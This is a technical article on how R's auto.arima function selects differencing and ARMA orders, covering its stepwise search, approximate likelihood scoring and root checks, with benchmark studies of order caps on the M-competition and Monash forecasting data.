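auto.arima chooses D before d and then applies the KPSS test to the seasonally differenced data. The order makes sense because a seasonal difference already contains a first difference:

$$1-B^{12} = (1-B)(1+B+B^2+\dots+B^{11})$$

A seasonal difference turns a straight-line trend into a constant, so many trending monthly series need D = 1 and nothing more.

In their 2008 paper, Hyndman and Khandakar set D to 0 or 1 using the Canova-Hansen test, whose null hypothesis is that the seasonal pattern is stable, with a fixed effect for each month. If the pattern changes enough over time, the test rejects the null and the procedure takes a seasonal difference. Canova and Hansen published critical values only for seasons of up to 12 periods. Hyndman and Khandakar computed values for seasons of up to 365 periods, found that they followed 0.269$m^{0.928}$ almost exactly,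 and used that formula for seasons longer than 12 periods.

A later version of the package made a different test the default. In its help page on RDocumentation, the first option is OCSB, whose null hypothesis is a seasonal unit root, the kind of changing pattern that calls for a seasonal difference. Version 8.3, which the change log *forecast (development version)* dates to April 2018, switched to a measure of seasonal strength. The software first splits the series into a trend, a seasonal component S and a remainder R, using a smoothing method called STL. The strength of the seasonality is

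$$F_S = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(S+R)}\right)$$

and auto.arima takes a seasonal difference if $F_S$ is above 0.64. If S and R are uncorrelated, this happens when the standard deviation of the seasonal component is more than 4/3 that of the remainder.

Hyndman and colleagues chose the threshold to minimize the MASE of auto.arima's forecasts on data from the M3 competition and its larger successor, M4, rather than deriving it from statistical theory. This is a sensible way to tune a forecasting tool, but it means auto.arima's scores on those two collections aren't entirely out of sample. The advantage is probably tiny, because only one number was fitted to thousands of series.

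Users can replace either default:

| Choice | Method | Null hypothesis | auto.arima differences if |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | KPSS (default) | stationary | the test rejects |
| d | Augmented Dickey-Fuller, Phillips-Perron | unit root | the test does not reject |
| D | Seasonal strength (default) | none | $F_S$ > 0.64 |
| D | Canova-Hansen | stable seasonal pattern | the test rejects |
| D | OCSB, HEGY | seasonal unit root | the test does not reject |

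OCSB and HEGY are the initials of the economists who devised the tests.

### A strong but stable seasonal pattern

Suppose a shop's sales peak every December by the same amount, apart from noise. The Canova-Hansen test would normally not reject its null, giving D = 0. Seasonal strength would be close to 1, so the current default sets D = 1. The older choice, D = 0, is right by the usual reasoning about unit roots, because the seasonal pattern never changes.

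For an ARIMA forecast, however, the newer answer is often better. The Canova-Hansen null includes a fixed effect for each month, and auto.arima's models have no such terms. With D = 0, the model can reproduce the seasonal peak only through its seasonal autoregressive and moving average terms, so the forecast peak shrinks, whereas with D = 1 it keeps its size. For example, if D = 0 and the only seasonal term is an autoregressive one with a coefficient of 0.9, a December that is normally 100 units above the mean is forecast to be 90 above it next year, 81 the year after and 73 in the third year.

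With D = 1, the forecast carries over noise from last December, which doubles the squared error if the model just repeats last year's value. A seasonal moving average term removes most of this extra error. With a coefficient of −0.8, the forecast is a weighted average of all past Decembers, with a weight of 0.2 on the latest, and its squared error is only 11% above the unavoidable minimum. Hyndman and Khandakar acknowledged the mismatch between the test and their models in 2008, but said they had still found the test useful.

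### Only two seasons of data

With 24 or fewer months of sales, auto.arima skips the measurement and sets D = 0. The code in *R/newarima2.R* also limits P and Q to the number of observations divided by 3m, rounded down, which is zero for series this short. The model therefore has no seasonal terms, so even if sales peaked in both Decembers, the forecast for the third will show no peak.

Skipping the measurement is defensible, because STL can hardly separate a seasonal pattern from noise in two years of data. Each month's seasonal estimate is then roughly the average of two values, which absorbs about half the variance even when the series is pure noise, so $F_S$ would be around 0.5. But a forecaster who knows that the business is seasonal should override the default and set D = 1 by hand, which at least lets the forecast repeat last year's pattern.

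With 25 to 35 months of data, auto.arima measures seasonal strength and may choose D = 1, but P and Q stay at zero. The forecast for December, for example, then relies on a single past December instead of averaging over several.

### A level shift that looks like a unit root

Another example is 100 observations of white noise whose mean jumps halfway through by one standard deviation of the noise. The series is stationary on each side of the jump, but the deviations from the overall mean are mostly negative before it and mostly positive after it, so their running totals grow large. The KPSS statistic is roughly 1.3, well above the critical value of 0.463, and auto.arima will usually choose d = 1.

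If the same jump happens ten observations before the end, the statistic averages only about 0.34, and auto.arima will usually leave the series undifferenced. *On the finite sample size and power of the generalized KPSS test* found that the false rejection rate of a refined version of the test also varied greatly with the position and size of the break.

For forecasting, this is nearly the reverse of what is needed. After the recent jump, the overall mean is 0.9 standard deviations too low, so forecasting with it gives a squared error of about 1.8 times the noise variance. An ARIMA(0,1,1) with $\theta_1$ = −0.8, which averages past values with most weight on the latest, would have an error of about 1.1 times the noise variance. The differenced model also does better after the jump in the middle, with an error of about 1.1 times the noise variance against 1.25 for the mean, so wrongly finding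 a unit root helps there. The gap would be smaller in practice, because with d = 0 auto.arima can add autoregressive terms that follow some of the shift.

### Hendry's case for extra differencing

Hyndman and Khandakar prefer few differences, but they cite the econometrician David Hendry for the contrary view. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, assumes that economies undergo sudden changes that no model anticipates. He divides forecast errors by their source and finds that serious, persistent bias comes from shifts in the long-run mean, while changes in the autoregressive coefficients mostly add variance.

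Suppose $\phi_1$ = 0.5 and the long-run mean jumps from 100 to 110. The series moves from 100 to 105, then 107.5, then 108.75. No method predicts the first step. A model that keeps the old mean forecasts 102.5 and 103.75 for the next two, and it continues to miss by 5 every period. The random walk forecasts 105 and 107.5, so it misses by 2.5, then 1.25, and soon by almost nothing. Hendry concludes that "overdifferencing need not be disadvantageous".

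The protection has a cost in variance, which Hendry also stresses. For one-step forecasts of a one-term autoregression, the two sides balance neatly. Once a shift of size δ has worked through, the model with the old mean has a squared bias of $(1-\phi_1)^2\delta^2$, while the random walk's extra variance is $\sigma^2(1-\phi_1)/(1+\phi_1)$. The random walk is more accurate if

$$\delta^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi_1^2}$$

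and the right-hand side is the variance of the series itself. Differencing therefore pays when the mean has moved by more than one standard deviation of the series. This overstates the benefit for a forecaster who refits the model every month, since the estimated mean gradually catches up. The threshold is the same at every horizon h, because the squared bias and the random walk's extra variance both grow in proportion to $(1-\phi_1^h)^2$.

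Hendry's argument is strongest for macroeconomic series, which go through policy changes and crises, and weaker for series such as a river's annual flow. He also warns that a forecast based on second differences may "over-insure", meaning that it is never badly wrong for long but only tracks the series and predicts no developments of interest.

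## The stepwise search, step by step

Once auto.arima has fixed d and D, every remaining candidate describes the same differenced data, so the criterion can rank them. The function still has to choose p, q, P and Q, and whether to include a constant. The forecast package's older function, `best.arima`, fitted every combination and kept the best. According to the package's change log, version 1.05 introduced auto.arima in May 2007 with a much faster stepwise search. Users can still run the old grid search by setting `stepwise = FALSE`.

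### Counting the candidates

By default, p and q can be at most 5, and P and Q at most 2. For monthly data, that allows 6 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations. If the data have been differenced at most once (d + D ≤ 1), each combination can be fitted with or without a constant, for a total of 648 models. A non-seasonal series has only p and q to choose, so there are 36 combinations, or 72 with an optional constant.

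*R/newarima2.R* also limits p and q to a third of the number of observations, so short series have fewer candidates. If the data are seasonal and the series is long enough to have seasonal terms, it also keeps p and q below m. Quarterly models therefore have at most three ordinary AR terms and three ordinary MA terms, since a fourth would have the same lag as the first seasonal term. That leaves 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations of p, q, P and Q.

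The exhaustive search also caps the sum p + q + P + Q at 5. According to R Documentation's *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series*, this cap applies only when the search is not stepwise. For monthly data, it leaves 21 choices of p and q if there are no seasonal terms, 15 for each of the two ways of having one seasonal term, 10 for each of the three ways of having two, 6 for each of the two ways of having three, and 3 if there are four. This gives 21 + 30 + 30 + 12 + 3 = 96 combinations of p, q, P and Q.

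| Series | Orders open to the stepwise search | Same, with optional constant | Orders open to the exhaustive search | Same, with optional constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-seasonal | 36 | 72 | 21 | 42 |
| Quarterly | 144 | 288 | 86 | 172 |
| Monthly | 324 | 648 | 96 | 192 |

At default settings, the "exhaustive" search therefore leaves out 228 of the 324 monthly combinations. One of these is ARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1), the model that the stepwise search fits first, whose orders add up to 6.

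The stepwise search is limited to 94 models instead of having an order cap. It never fits the same model twice, and a non-seasonal series has at most 72 possible models, so at default settings the limit cannot stop a non-seasonal search. It can stop a monthly search, where 94 is about 15% of the 648 possible models. For a monthly series with both a first and a seasonal difference, the models cannot include a constant, and the exhaustive search fits 96 models, two more than the stepwise limit.

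### The algorithm

The pseudocode below combines Hyndman and Khandakar's description with details from the current R source. For non-seasonal data, the seasonal orders are all zero and the search skips the seasonal steps.

```
choose d and D
allow a constant if d + D is 0 or 1

fit these models, with a constant if allowed:
    ARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1)
    ARIMA(0,d,0)(0,D,0)
    ARIMA(1,d,0)(1,D,0)
    ARIMA(0,d,1)(0,D,1)
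if a constant is allowed, also fit:
    ARIMA(0,d,0)(0,D,0) without a constant
current = the model with the lowest score

repeat
    go through the neighbours of current in this sequence:
        P-1,  Q-1,  P+1,  Q+1
        P-1 and Q-1,  P-1 and Q+1,  P+1 and Q-1,  P+1 and Q+1
        p-1,  q-1,  p+1,  q+1
        p-1 and q-1,  p-1 and q+1,  p+1 and q-1,  p+1 and q+1
        switch the constant on or off (if allowed)
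    for each neighbour:
        skip it if it breaks a cap or has been fitted before
        end the search if 94 models have been fitted
        fit it
        if its score is lower than the score of current:
            current = this neighbour
            go back to the start of the sequence
until no neighbour has a lower score

if the scores were approximate, refit by full likelihood
return the model
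```

The starting models range from the simplest possible model to a fairly flexible one. If a series has fewer than ten observations, the flexible one is reduced to at most one autoregressive term and one moving-average term, with no seasonal terms.

A model has up to 17 neighbours: eight that change the seasonal orders P and Q, eight that change the ordinary orders p and q, and one that switches the constant. A move that changes the orders can alter one or both members of a pair, each up or down by one, but it cannot change both pairs. Since p and q range from 0 to 5, and P and Q from 0 to 2, every order within the caps is at most four moves from ARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1), with three moves in p and q and one in P and Q. Because these distances are short, the search misses a good model mainly when every route to it passes through a worse one.

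The search moves to the first neighbour that improves the score instead of fitting all 17 and picking the best, so the order in which it tries them matters. Hyndman and Khandakar don't specify that order, but the code fixes it. Suppose removing the seasonal autoregressive term would lower AICc by 0.1 and removing an ordinary one would lower it by 5. The search removes the seasonal term and starts the sequence again. It changes p or q only when none of the eight seasonal neighbours is an improvement, so it largely settles the seasonal part first. Within each group of four single changes, it tries smaller models before larger ones.

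Moving to a better model at once saves fits, because the search skips the remaining neighbours of the model it leaves. A monthly search with an optional constant can end after 11 fits if the model without any autoregressive or moving average terms is the best of the starting models and none of its neighbours is better. If ARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1) is the best of the starting models and stays the best, the search ends after 22. Longer searches make several moves, each of which adds new neighbours to try. If a search reaches 94 models and still has neighbours to try, auto.arima returns the best model so far, with a warning unless the 94th model was itself an improvement.

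### A quirk in the handling of constants

The fifth starting model, the one without a constant, isn't in the published algorithm. When it wins, the R code records it as the best model so far but does not switch the constant off for the rest of the search. The neighbours it tries next therefore all have a constant, even though the best model so far does not.

For example, suppose a non-seasonal series has d = 1 and the random walk without drift wins at the start. The code has already fitted ARIMA(1,1,0) and ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift, and both lost. The only new neighbour is ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift. If that loses too, the search ends without fitting ARIMA(1,1,0) or ARIMA(0,1,1) without drift. With 100 changes and no true drift, adding an autoregressive term to a driftless model would lower the AICc if its coefficient were above roughly 0.14. In this search, the coefficient needs to be above about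 0.20, because the improvement in fit must also offset the AICc penalty for an unnecessary drift.

The effect occurs only when autocorrelation is weak, and a coefficient of 0.15 is poorly estimated on series that short anyway, so leaving it out makes little difference. The exhaustive search avoids this problem because it fits each order both with and without a constant.

This is one of several differences between the published algorithm and the current function. R Documentation mentions "minor variations", and the change log lists an improved stepwise search in version 8.5 without describing the improvement. Bugs in some old versions also affected the chosen model. Version 3.23 returned an ARIMA(0,0,0) about half the time, a bug fixed in version 3.24 in July 2012. Two papers that compare a new method with auto.arima may therefore have used somewhat different procedures.

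### Models that the search rejects

Some fitted models have a good score but are unsafe to forecast with. auto.arima gives these an infinite score, so they can never become the current model.

Most rejections concern roots close to 1. In a one-term autoregression, the expression $1 - \phi_1 B$ is zero when $B = 1/\phi_1$, and the model is stationary only if this root is larger than 1 in absolute value. If the root is barely above 1, the model is almost a random walk, and another difference would usually describe the series better. A moving average root close to 1 means that the moving average nearly cancels a difference already taken. The software computes all the roots of the autoregressive and moving average parts, each including its seasonal terms. Hyndman and Khandakar reject a model if any root is below 1.001 in absolute value. The current code uses 1.01, probably since version 6.0,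 which the change log describes as stricter on near-unit-roots.

For a non-seasonal model with one term, the stricter threshold only lowers the largest acceptable coefficient from 0.999 to 0.990. It makes a much bigger difference to seasonal terms. A single seasonal term with coefficient $\Phi_1$ has roots whose absolute value is $|\Phi_1|^{-1/m}$, and taking the m-th root pulls them towards 1. With monthly data and a coefficient of 0.9, the roots have absolute value 1.009 and the code rejects the model. The largest coefficient that passes is $1.01^{-m}$:

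| Seasonal period m | Largest coefficient, threshold 1.001 | Largest coefficient, threshold 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no season) | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.961 |
| 12 | 0.988 | 0.887 |
| 24 | 0.976 | 0.788 |
| 52 | 0.949 | 0.596 |

The earlier example of a December peak shrinking when D = 0 used a seasonal autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, which is therefore just too large for auto.arima to accept today. With the largest acceptable coefficient, the peak would shrink slightly faster.

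The same limits apply to a seasonal moving average, where they make forecasts of a stable seasonal pattern less accurate. If auto.arima seasonally differences such a pattern, the ideal coefficient is −1, which gives all past Decembers equal weight. The closest acceptable value for monthly data is −0.887, which gives the latest December a weight of 0.113 and raises the squared error about 6% above the minimum. For weekly data the closest value is −0.596, which gives the latest year a weight of 0.40 and raises the squared error about 25% above the minimum.

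The code also discards the whole model when a coefficient is past the limit, instead of moving the coefficient back to it. If the estimate for a monthly series is −0.95, the search has to look for another order, perhaps one with two seasonal terms. Weekly data with a stable yearly pattern are thus a poor match for the default search, even apart from how long the fits take.

The remaining estimation checks reject a model if the optimiser stops with an error, if the score is undefined, or if the estimated variance of any coefficient is negative. Hyndman and Khandakar reason that a model the software has trouble fitting probably describes the series badly. Rejecting such models is sensible for a function that runs unattended on thousands of series, although an optimiser can also fail on a good model because it started from poor initial values.

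Hyndman and Khandakar argue that the algorithm always returns a valid model, because the number of models is finite and the starting model with no autoregressive or moving average terms has no roots that could fail the check. The code still contains an error message for the case where nothing fits. According to the change log, early versions occasionally returned no model until a correction in January 2008.

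### Approximate scores for long series

Full maximum likelihood is slow because the software recomputes the likelihood of the whole series for every trial value of the coefficients. To save time, auto.arima ranks the candidates by an approximation when the series has more than 150 observations or a seasonal period above 12. The length threshold was 100 observations when version 1.08 introduced the approximation in November 2007.

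The approximation replaces the likelihood with the conditional sum of squares, so called because it treats the first few observations as given and sets the unknown errors before them to zero. Every later error can then be calculated in turn. For a one-term moving average with a mean of zero and the three values 4, 2 and −1, setting $\theta_1$ = 0.5 gives errors of 4, then 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, then −1 − 0.5 × 0 = −1, and their squares sum to 17. With $\theta_1$ = 0.2, the errors are 4, 1.2 and −1.24, and the sum is 19.0. The software looks for the coefficient with the smallest sum. The full likelihood accounts for all possible values of the error before the first observation, which takes more computation for each coefficient tried.

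With $\hat\sigma^2$ as the average squared error from this calculation, the approximate score is

$$\text{AIC} \approx \text{offset} + T\log\hat\sigma^2 + 2K$$

and the AICc and BIC corrections follow as usual. To find the offset, the code fits ARIMA(0,d,0)(0,D,0) once by full likelihood and calculates

$$\text{offset} = -2\log L_0 - N\log\hat\sigma_0^2$$

where the subscript 0 refers to that simple model and N is the number of observations before differencing. The offset is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Its purpose is to bring the printed scores onto the scale of the final AIC. For differenced data the match is only rough, because the offset counts N observations and the scores count the T that remain. With one seasonal difference of monthly data and an error variance of 100, the approximate scores come out about 12 × log 100 = 55 points too low. This looks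 alarming next to the final model's AIC, but it is harmless.

At the end, the code sorts all the models it fitted by approximate score, refits the top one by full likelihood and checks it again. If that model fails, the code moves on to the next, and it returns the first one that passes. It does not compare the full-likelihood scores of the leading candidates, so the refit won't correct the order if the approximation has ranked two close models wrongly.

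For very long series, the user can speed up selection further by setting the `truncate` argument to the number of most recent observations to use.

### A search from start to finish

*Estimating the ARMA orders*, a section of an online course text, includes a trace of the algorithm run on 1,000 values simulated from a two-term autoregression. The KPSS test gave d = 0, and the series is long enough for the algorithm to use approximate scores. All models include a mean unless the table indicates otherwise.

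| Fit | Model | AICc | Role in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARIMA(2,0,2) | 2824.88 | starting model, becomes current |
| 2 | ARIMA(0,0,0) | 4430.87 | starting model |
| 3 | ARIMA(1,0,0) | 2842.79 | starting model |
| 4 | ARIMA(0,0,1) | 3690.51 | starting model |
| 5 | ARIMA(0,0,0), zero mean | 4602.31 | starting model |
| 6 | ARIMA(1,0,2) | 2827.42 | p − 1 |
| 7 | ARIMA(2,0,1) | 2825.24 | q − 1 |
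| 8 | ARIMA(3,0,2) | 2830.18 | p + 1 |
| 9 | ARIMA(2,0,3) | 2826.50 | q + 1 |
| 10 | ARIMA(1,0,1) | 2825.44 | p − 1 and q − 1 |
| 11 | ARIMA(1,0,3) | 2829.36 | p − 1 and q + 1 |
| 12 | ARIMA(3,0,1) | infinite | p + 1 and q − 1, rejected |
| 13 | ARIMA(3,0,3) | 2825.77 | p + 1 and q + 1 |
| 14 | ARIMA(2,0,2), zero mean | 2829.54 | constant switched off |

None of the nine neighbours improves on ARIMA(2,0,2), so the search ends at its starting model. Refitting it by full likelihood gives an AICc of 2831.23.

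### Local minima

*Estimating the ARMA orders* also ran the exhaustive search on the same series, fitting 42 models. ARIMA(2,0,0), which has the same form as the process that generated the data, had a lower approximate score than ARIMA(2,0,2), at 2823.77, and so did ARIMA(4,0,1), at 2823.85. The stepwise search never fitted either model because neither is a neighbour of ARIMA(2,0,2). ARIMA(2,0,2) is a local minimum, with a lower score than every model one step away but not the lowest overall.

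Removing one moving average term from ARIMA(2,0,2) lowers the penalty by 2.0 points but worsens the fit by 2.4, so the score rises by 0.4 and the search stays where it is. Removing the other term as well would lower the penalty by another 2.0 points and worsen the fit by only 0.6, but the search can't reach that model without first moving to one with a higher score.

The starting point also matters. Users can change it through the arguments `start.p` and `start.q`, and because the exhaustive search printed all the scores, one can work out what a search starting from ARIMA(1,0,1) would have done:

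| Fit | Model | AICc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARIMA(1,0,1) | 2825.44 | best of the five starting models |
| 6 | ARIMA(2,0,1) | 2825.24 | lower, becomes current |
| 7 | ARIMA(2,0,0) | 2823.77 | lower, becomes current |
| 8 | ARIMA(3,0,0) | 2826.24 | higher |
| 9 | ARIMA(3,0,1) | infinite | rejected |
| 10 | ARIMA(2,0,0), zero mean | 2828.99 | higher, search ends |

This search finds the model with the lowest score in ten fits instead of fourteen, but that result depends on the order in which the code tries neighbours. ARIMA(2,0,2) also improves on ARIMA(1,0,1), so if the code tried upward diagonal moves first, the search would have moved there and got stuck. Nothing suggests that smaller starting models are better in general, since a search that starts from a small model could just as easily get stuck on a series that needs several terms.

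The approximation is also part of the reason the search stopped at ARIMA(2,0,2). Under full likelihood, the maximum log likelihood is −1409.57 for ARIMA(2,0,2) and −1409.77 for ARIMA(2,0,0). ARIMA(2,0,1) is nested between these models, so its maximum must lie between those values. Its AICc is therefore between about 2829.2 and 2829.6, at least 1.6 points better than the 2831.23 of ARIMA(2,0,2). A search using full-likelihood scores would not have stopped at ARIMA(2,0,2). The approximation understated the AICc of ARIMA(2,0,2) by 6.4 points and that of ARIMA(2,0,0) by 3.8. These errors differ by about 2.5 points, more than twice the 1.1 points that separated the two models in the ranking.

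When computed with the full likelihood, the AICc of the chosen model, ARIMA(2,0,2), is 3.7 points higher than that of ARIMA(2,0,0), but this makes almost no difference to the forecasts. A shock of 1 raises the forecasts for the next four periods by 0.77, 0.71, 0.65 and 0.61 under ARIMA(2,0,2), and by 0.77, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.61 under ARIMA(2,0,0). The two extra terms mostly cancel each other out, which also explains why the coefficients of ARIMA(2,0,2) are so uncertain. Its first autoregressive coefficient, for example, is 0.28 with a standard error of 1.13.

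Even a perfect search would not always find the true order. *Estimating the ARMA orders* simulated 100 shorter series, each with 100 values, from an autoregression with coefficients 0.8 and 0.1, and let auto.arima choose only p. The function chose p = 1 for 71 series, the true p = 2 for 22, and p = 3 for 7. A search over a single order is unlikely to miss the model with the lowest AICc, so these results mainly reflect AICc, which tends to leave out a coefficient as small as 0.1 when there are only 100 observations.

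### The GNP example

*On some extensions to GA package* (Scrucca, 2016) compares auto.arima with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection that keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and randomly alters them, and favours those with better scores. Both methods used BIC on quarterly US gross national product from 1947 to the third quarter of 2002 (223 values). The genetic algorithm chose ARIMA(2,2,1) and auto.arima chose ARIMA(1,2,1).

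The genetic algorithm's model, ARIMA(2,2,1), has a slightly lower BIC, 2259.615 against 2259.622. Its extra coefficient lowers −2 log L by 5.4, almost exactly the BIC penalty for one more coefficient at this sample size. The difference is larger in AICc, auto.arima's default criterion, which is 2246.21 for ARIMA(2,2,1) and 2249.54 for the smaller model. Scrucca also found that the smaller model's residuals were still autocorrelated at several lags, and concluded that the second autoregressive term was needed.

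The approximation, which is used because the series has more than 150 observations, is a more probable cause than the stepwise search getting stuck in a local minimum. The two models are neighbours, so the search could not have stopped at ARIMA(1,2,1) without fitting ARIMA(2,2,1), unless it reached the model limit, which is very unlikely here. Either the approximate BIC ranked the two models in the opposite order, which could easily happen when the true difference is 0.007, or the approximate fit of ARIMA(2,2,1) failed the root check. Its moving average coefficient is −0.97 by full likelihood, close to the limit of −0.99. In either case, the final refit would not have changed the choice, because it refits the models in ranked order and stops at the first one that passes.

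The example isn't a strong argument for genetic algorithms either. Scrucca's version could choose p and q from 0 to 7 and d from 0 to 3, giving 8 × 4 × 8 = 256 possible models. It ran four populations of 12 candidates for 280 generations, or up to 13,440 evaluations, so fitting all 256 models would have been simpler. It also compared BIC across different values of d, which here gives each extra difference an unfair advantage of about 10 points. The comparison with auto.arima is still fair because both methods selected d = 2.

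R Documentation recommends setting both `stepwise = FALSE` and `approximation = FALSE` for anyone who has a single series to analyse and time to spare. For the GNP series, `approximation = FALSE` matters more. With full-likelihood scores, even the stepwise search would have moved on from ARIMA(1,2,1), because its neighbour's BIC is lower, though only by 0.007.

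## What limiting the search does to accuracy and computing time

For the GNP series, a shortcut led auto.arima to choose a model with a slightly worse score than a neighbouring model. One series can't show how much accuracy such shortcuts lose on average or how much time they save. Several teams have measured both on thousands of series, though mostly for a cap on the model's order.

### The kinds of limit

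A user can restrict the work in six ways, five of which have their own arguments in R Documentation's entry for auto.arima:

| Limit | Argument in auto.arima | Default | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order caps | `max.p`, `max.q`, `max.P`, `max.Q`; `max.order` for the exhaustive search | 5, 5, 2, 2; 5 | the orders open to the search |
| Stepwise search | `stepwise` | on | which of those orders it fits |
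| Model limit | `nmodels` | 94 | how many models a stepwise search fits |
| Approximate fitting | `approximation` | on above 150 observations or with a season longer than 12 | the score |
| Shortened history | `truncate` | off | the data behind the score |
| Iteration cap | none of its own | – | how close each fit gets to its best coefficients |

The first three limits decide which models the software fits. Approximate fitting and a shortened history keep the same list of models but change the scores used to rank them. An iteration cap stops the numerical search for a model's coefficients after a set number of steps. It is the only limit that changes neither the candidates nor the ranking criterion, because with enough steps each fit would reach the same score as it would without the cap. A time limit is cruder, since a series that takes too long to fit gets a fixed fallback model. *TACTiS*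 (2022), a paper on a neural forecasting method, switched to ARIMA(1,0,1) after 30 minutes in its experiments.

### Order caps on 50,045 monthly series

Petropoulos and colleagues ran the largest test of order caps. They used the monthly series from three forecasting contests, the M competition of 1982 and its successors M3 and M4, and held back the last 18 months of each series. For each K from 1 to 8, they searched exhaustively through every order with p + q + P + Q no greater than K and chose a model by AICc. There are (K+1)(K+2)(K+3)(K+4)/24 such orders, which gives 5 at K = 1 and 495 at K = 8. An optional constant, handled as in auto.arima, could double the number of fits. R's own exhaustive search also limits P and Q to 2, so it has 96 orders at K = 5 instead of 126.

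The point forecasts were scored by MASE and the 95% prediction intervals by a scaled interval score. The interval score is the width of the interval, plus 40 times the distance from the actual value to the nearest endpoint if the value falls outside the interval. An interval from 100 to 140 scores 40 if the actual value is 120, and 40 + 40 × 3 = 160 if it is 143. Dividing this score by the same naive error as in MASE makes it comparable across series. Lower is better for both measures.

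| K | Orders in the pool | MASE | Interval score | Seconds per series | Series whose chosen order differs from K − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.962 | 8.969 | 0.027 | – |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 8.727 | 0.144 | 77.4% |
| 3 | 35 | 0.933 | 8.745 | 0.850 | 64.7% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.931 | 8.762 | 4.281 | 54.7% |
| 5 | 126 | 0.932 | 8.800 | 16.065 | 46.9% |
| 6 | 210 | 0.935 | 8.891 | 48.102 | 41.2% |
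| 7 | 330 | 0.938 | 8.970 | 119.458 | 36.4% |
| 8 | 495 | 0.941 | 9.111 | 255.347 | 32.3% |

The point forecasts are most accurate with the cap at K = 4, but those from K = 2 to K = 8 are all within about 1% of the best. Only K = 1 is clearly too restrictive, with a MASE 3.3% above the minimum. The interval score is best at K = 2, no better at K = 7 than at K = 1, and worst at K = 8. Petropoulos and colleagues repeated the interval comparison at levels from 80% to 99%, and a cap of 2 or 3 was best at every level. At every cap, the actual values fell outside the intervals more often than they should have, and K = 1 came closest to the stated coverage.

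Computing time grows much faster than the number of candidate models because the added models are slower to fit. Between K = 1 and K = 8, the number of orders rises 99-fold and the time about 9,500-fold. Raising K from 1 to 2 adds ten orders and 0.12 seconds, or about 0.01 seconds per order. Raising it from 7 to 8 adds 165 orders and 136 seconds, or about 0.8 seconds per order. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute the computing time mainly to high seasonal orders, P and Q, then to p and q, and found that series length mattered less.

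The return on that time falls quickly:

- From K = 1 to K = 2, MASE drops 2.5% for about a tenth of a second per series.
- From K = 2 to K = 3, it drops another 0.5% for 0.7 seconds.
- From K = 3 to K = 4, it drops 0.2% for 3.4 seconds.
- From K = 4 to K = 5, the search takes nearly 12 seconds longer and MASE is marginally worse.

R's default cap of 5 for the exhaustive search is therefore about right for accuracy on these data, but a cap of 4 would take roughly a quarter of the time.

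### How often the chosen model changes

Each pool contains the whole of the previous one, so the choice can change only when a model whose orders add up to exactly K has the lowest AICc. The last column of the table therefore implies that at K = 8, 32.3% of the series received a model of total order eight, the largest available, though Petropoulos and colleagues don't point this out. A cap of 9 would presumably have changed many of those choices again.

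Series whose model did not change kept the same forecasts, so the rise in average MASE from 0.938 to 0.941 must come entirely from the 32.3% that moved to a larger model. Their MASE must have risen by about 0.01 on average. This loss is small, but the forecaster also spends 136 seconds of computing time.

Petropoulos and colleagues used Diebold-Mariano tests, which compare two sets of forecast errors at each horizon, to check whether the differences could be due to chance. The tightest cap, K = 1, was significantly worse than the higher ones, especially on MASE. On MASE, K = 4 was never significantly worse than any other cap and was significantly better than caps of 6 and above 61% of the time. On the interval score, K = 2 was never significantly worse than any other cap and was significantly better than caps of 6 and above 94% of the time. Tests on 50,045 series can detect very small differences,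 so these results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its importance.

The results for the other methods in the study help show how much a 1% difference matters. LightGBM, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees and was trained on all the series together, had a MASE of 0.921 and took 7.7 seconds per series. Its lead over the best ARIMA pool was as large as the loss from raising the cap from 4 to 8. A search over just eight exponential smoothing models had a MASE of 0.942 and took 0.365 seconds per series. The ARIMA search at K = 8 was about as accurate but took 700 times as long. The exponential smoothing pool also had a better interval score (8.201) than any of the ARIMA pools.

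Limiting the search helped exponential smoothing far more than ARIMA. With all 19 applicable exponential smoothing models in the pool, the MASE was 1.046 and the interval score 2,375, because four models with multiplicative trends produced explosive forecasts. Removing only those four lowered the MASE to 0.947. A cap on ARIMA orders doesn't specifically remove models that produce explosive forecasts, so it has a smaller effect.

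Three features of the study limit how widely the result applies. About 96% of the series come from M4, so the averages mostly describe monthly M4 data. Each series contributes forecasts from a single starting point. The study used only exhaustive search, so it did not test the stepwise search that most users run. Using AIC or BIC instead of AICc gave very similar results.

### A cap of two in Google's BigQuery

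*ARIMA_PLUS* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the forecasting system in BigQuery, Google's cloud database. The system removes holiday effects, outliers, seasonal patterns and level shifts from a series in separate steps, then fits an ARIMA model to the remaining trend. This last step follows auto.arima, with KPSS tests for d and AIC for p, q and the drift, but it leaves out seasonal terms because fitting them takes too much time and memory. The system handles seasonality with a version of STL instead.

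The order cap therefore applies to p + q alone. Cheng and colleagues tested different caps on the Monash forecasting repository, a public collection of 42 datasets ranging from hourly electricity use to yearly tourism. Raising the cap lengthened training considerably and made MASE slightly worse. They set the default to 2, which leaves six combinations of p and q: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2). Both teams suspect that the information criterion is part of the reason accuracy did not improve.

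The agreement is encouraging because the Monash collection includes hourly, daily and weekly data, which the monthly study lacks. It is weaker evidence about auto.arima itself. If STL has already removed the seasonal pattern, a high order has less structure left to capture, so a cap of 2 reduces accuracy less than it might in a model that has to describe both trend and seasonality. On the monthly data, where ARIMA had to describe both, K = 2 had a MASE 0.8% above the best.

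### Very long series

In theory, high orders should do less harm on a very long series, because the estimation error that each extra coefficient adds shrinks as the series gets longer. However, *Distributed ARIMA Models for Ultra-long Time Series* (2020) warns that a wider range of orders would make an automatic search take unacceptably long. The paper uses ten series of hourly electricity demand in New England from 2003 to 2017, each with about 124,000 values.

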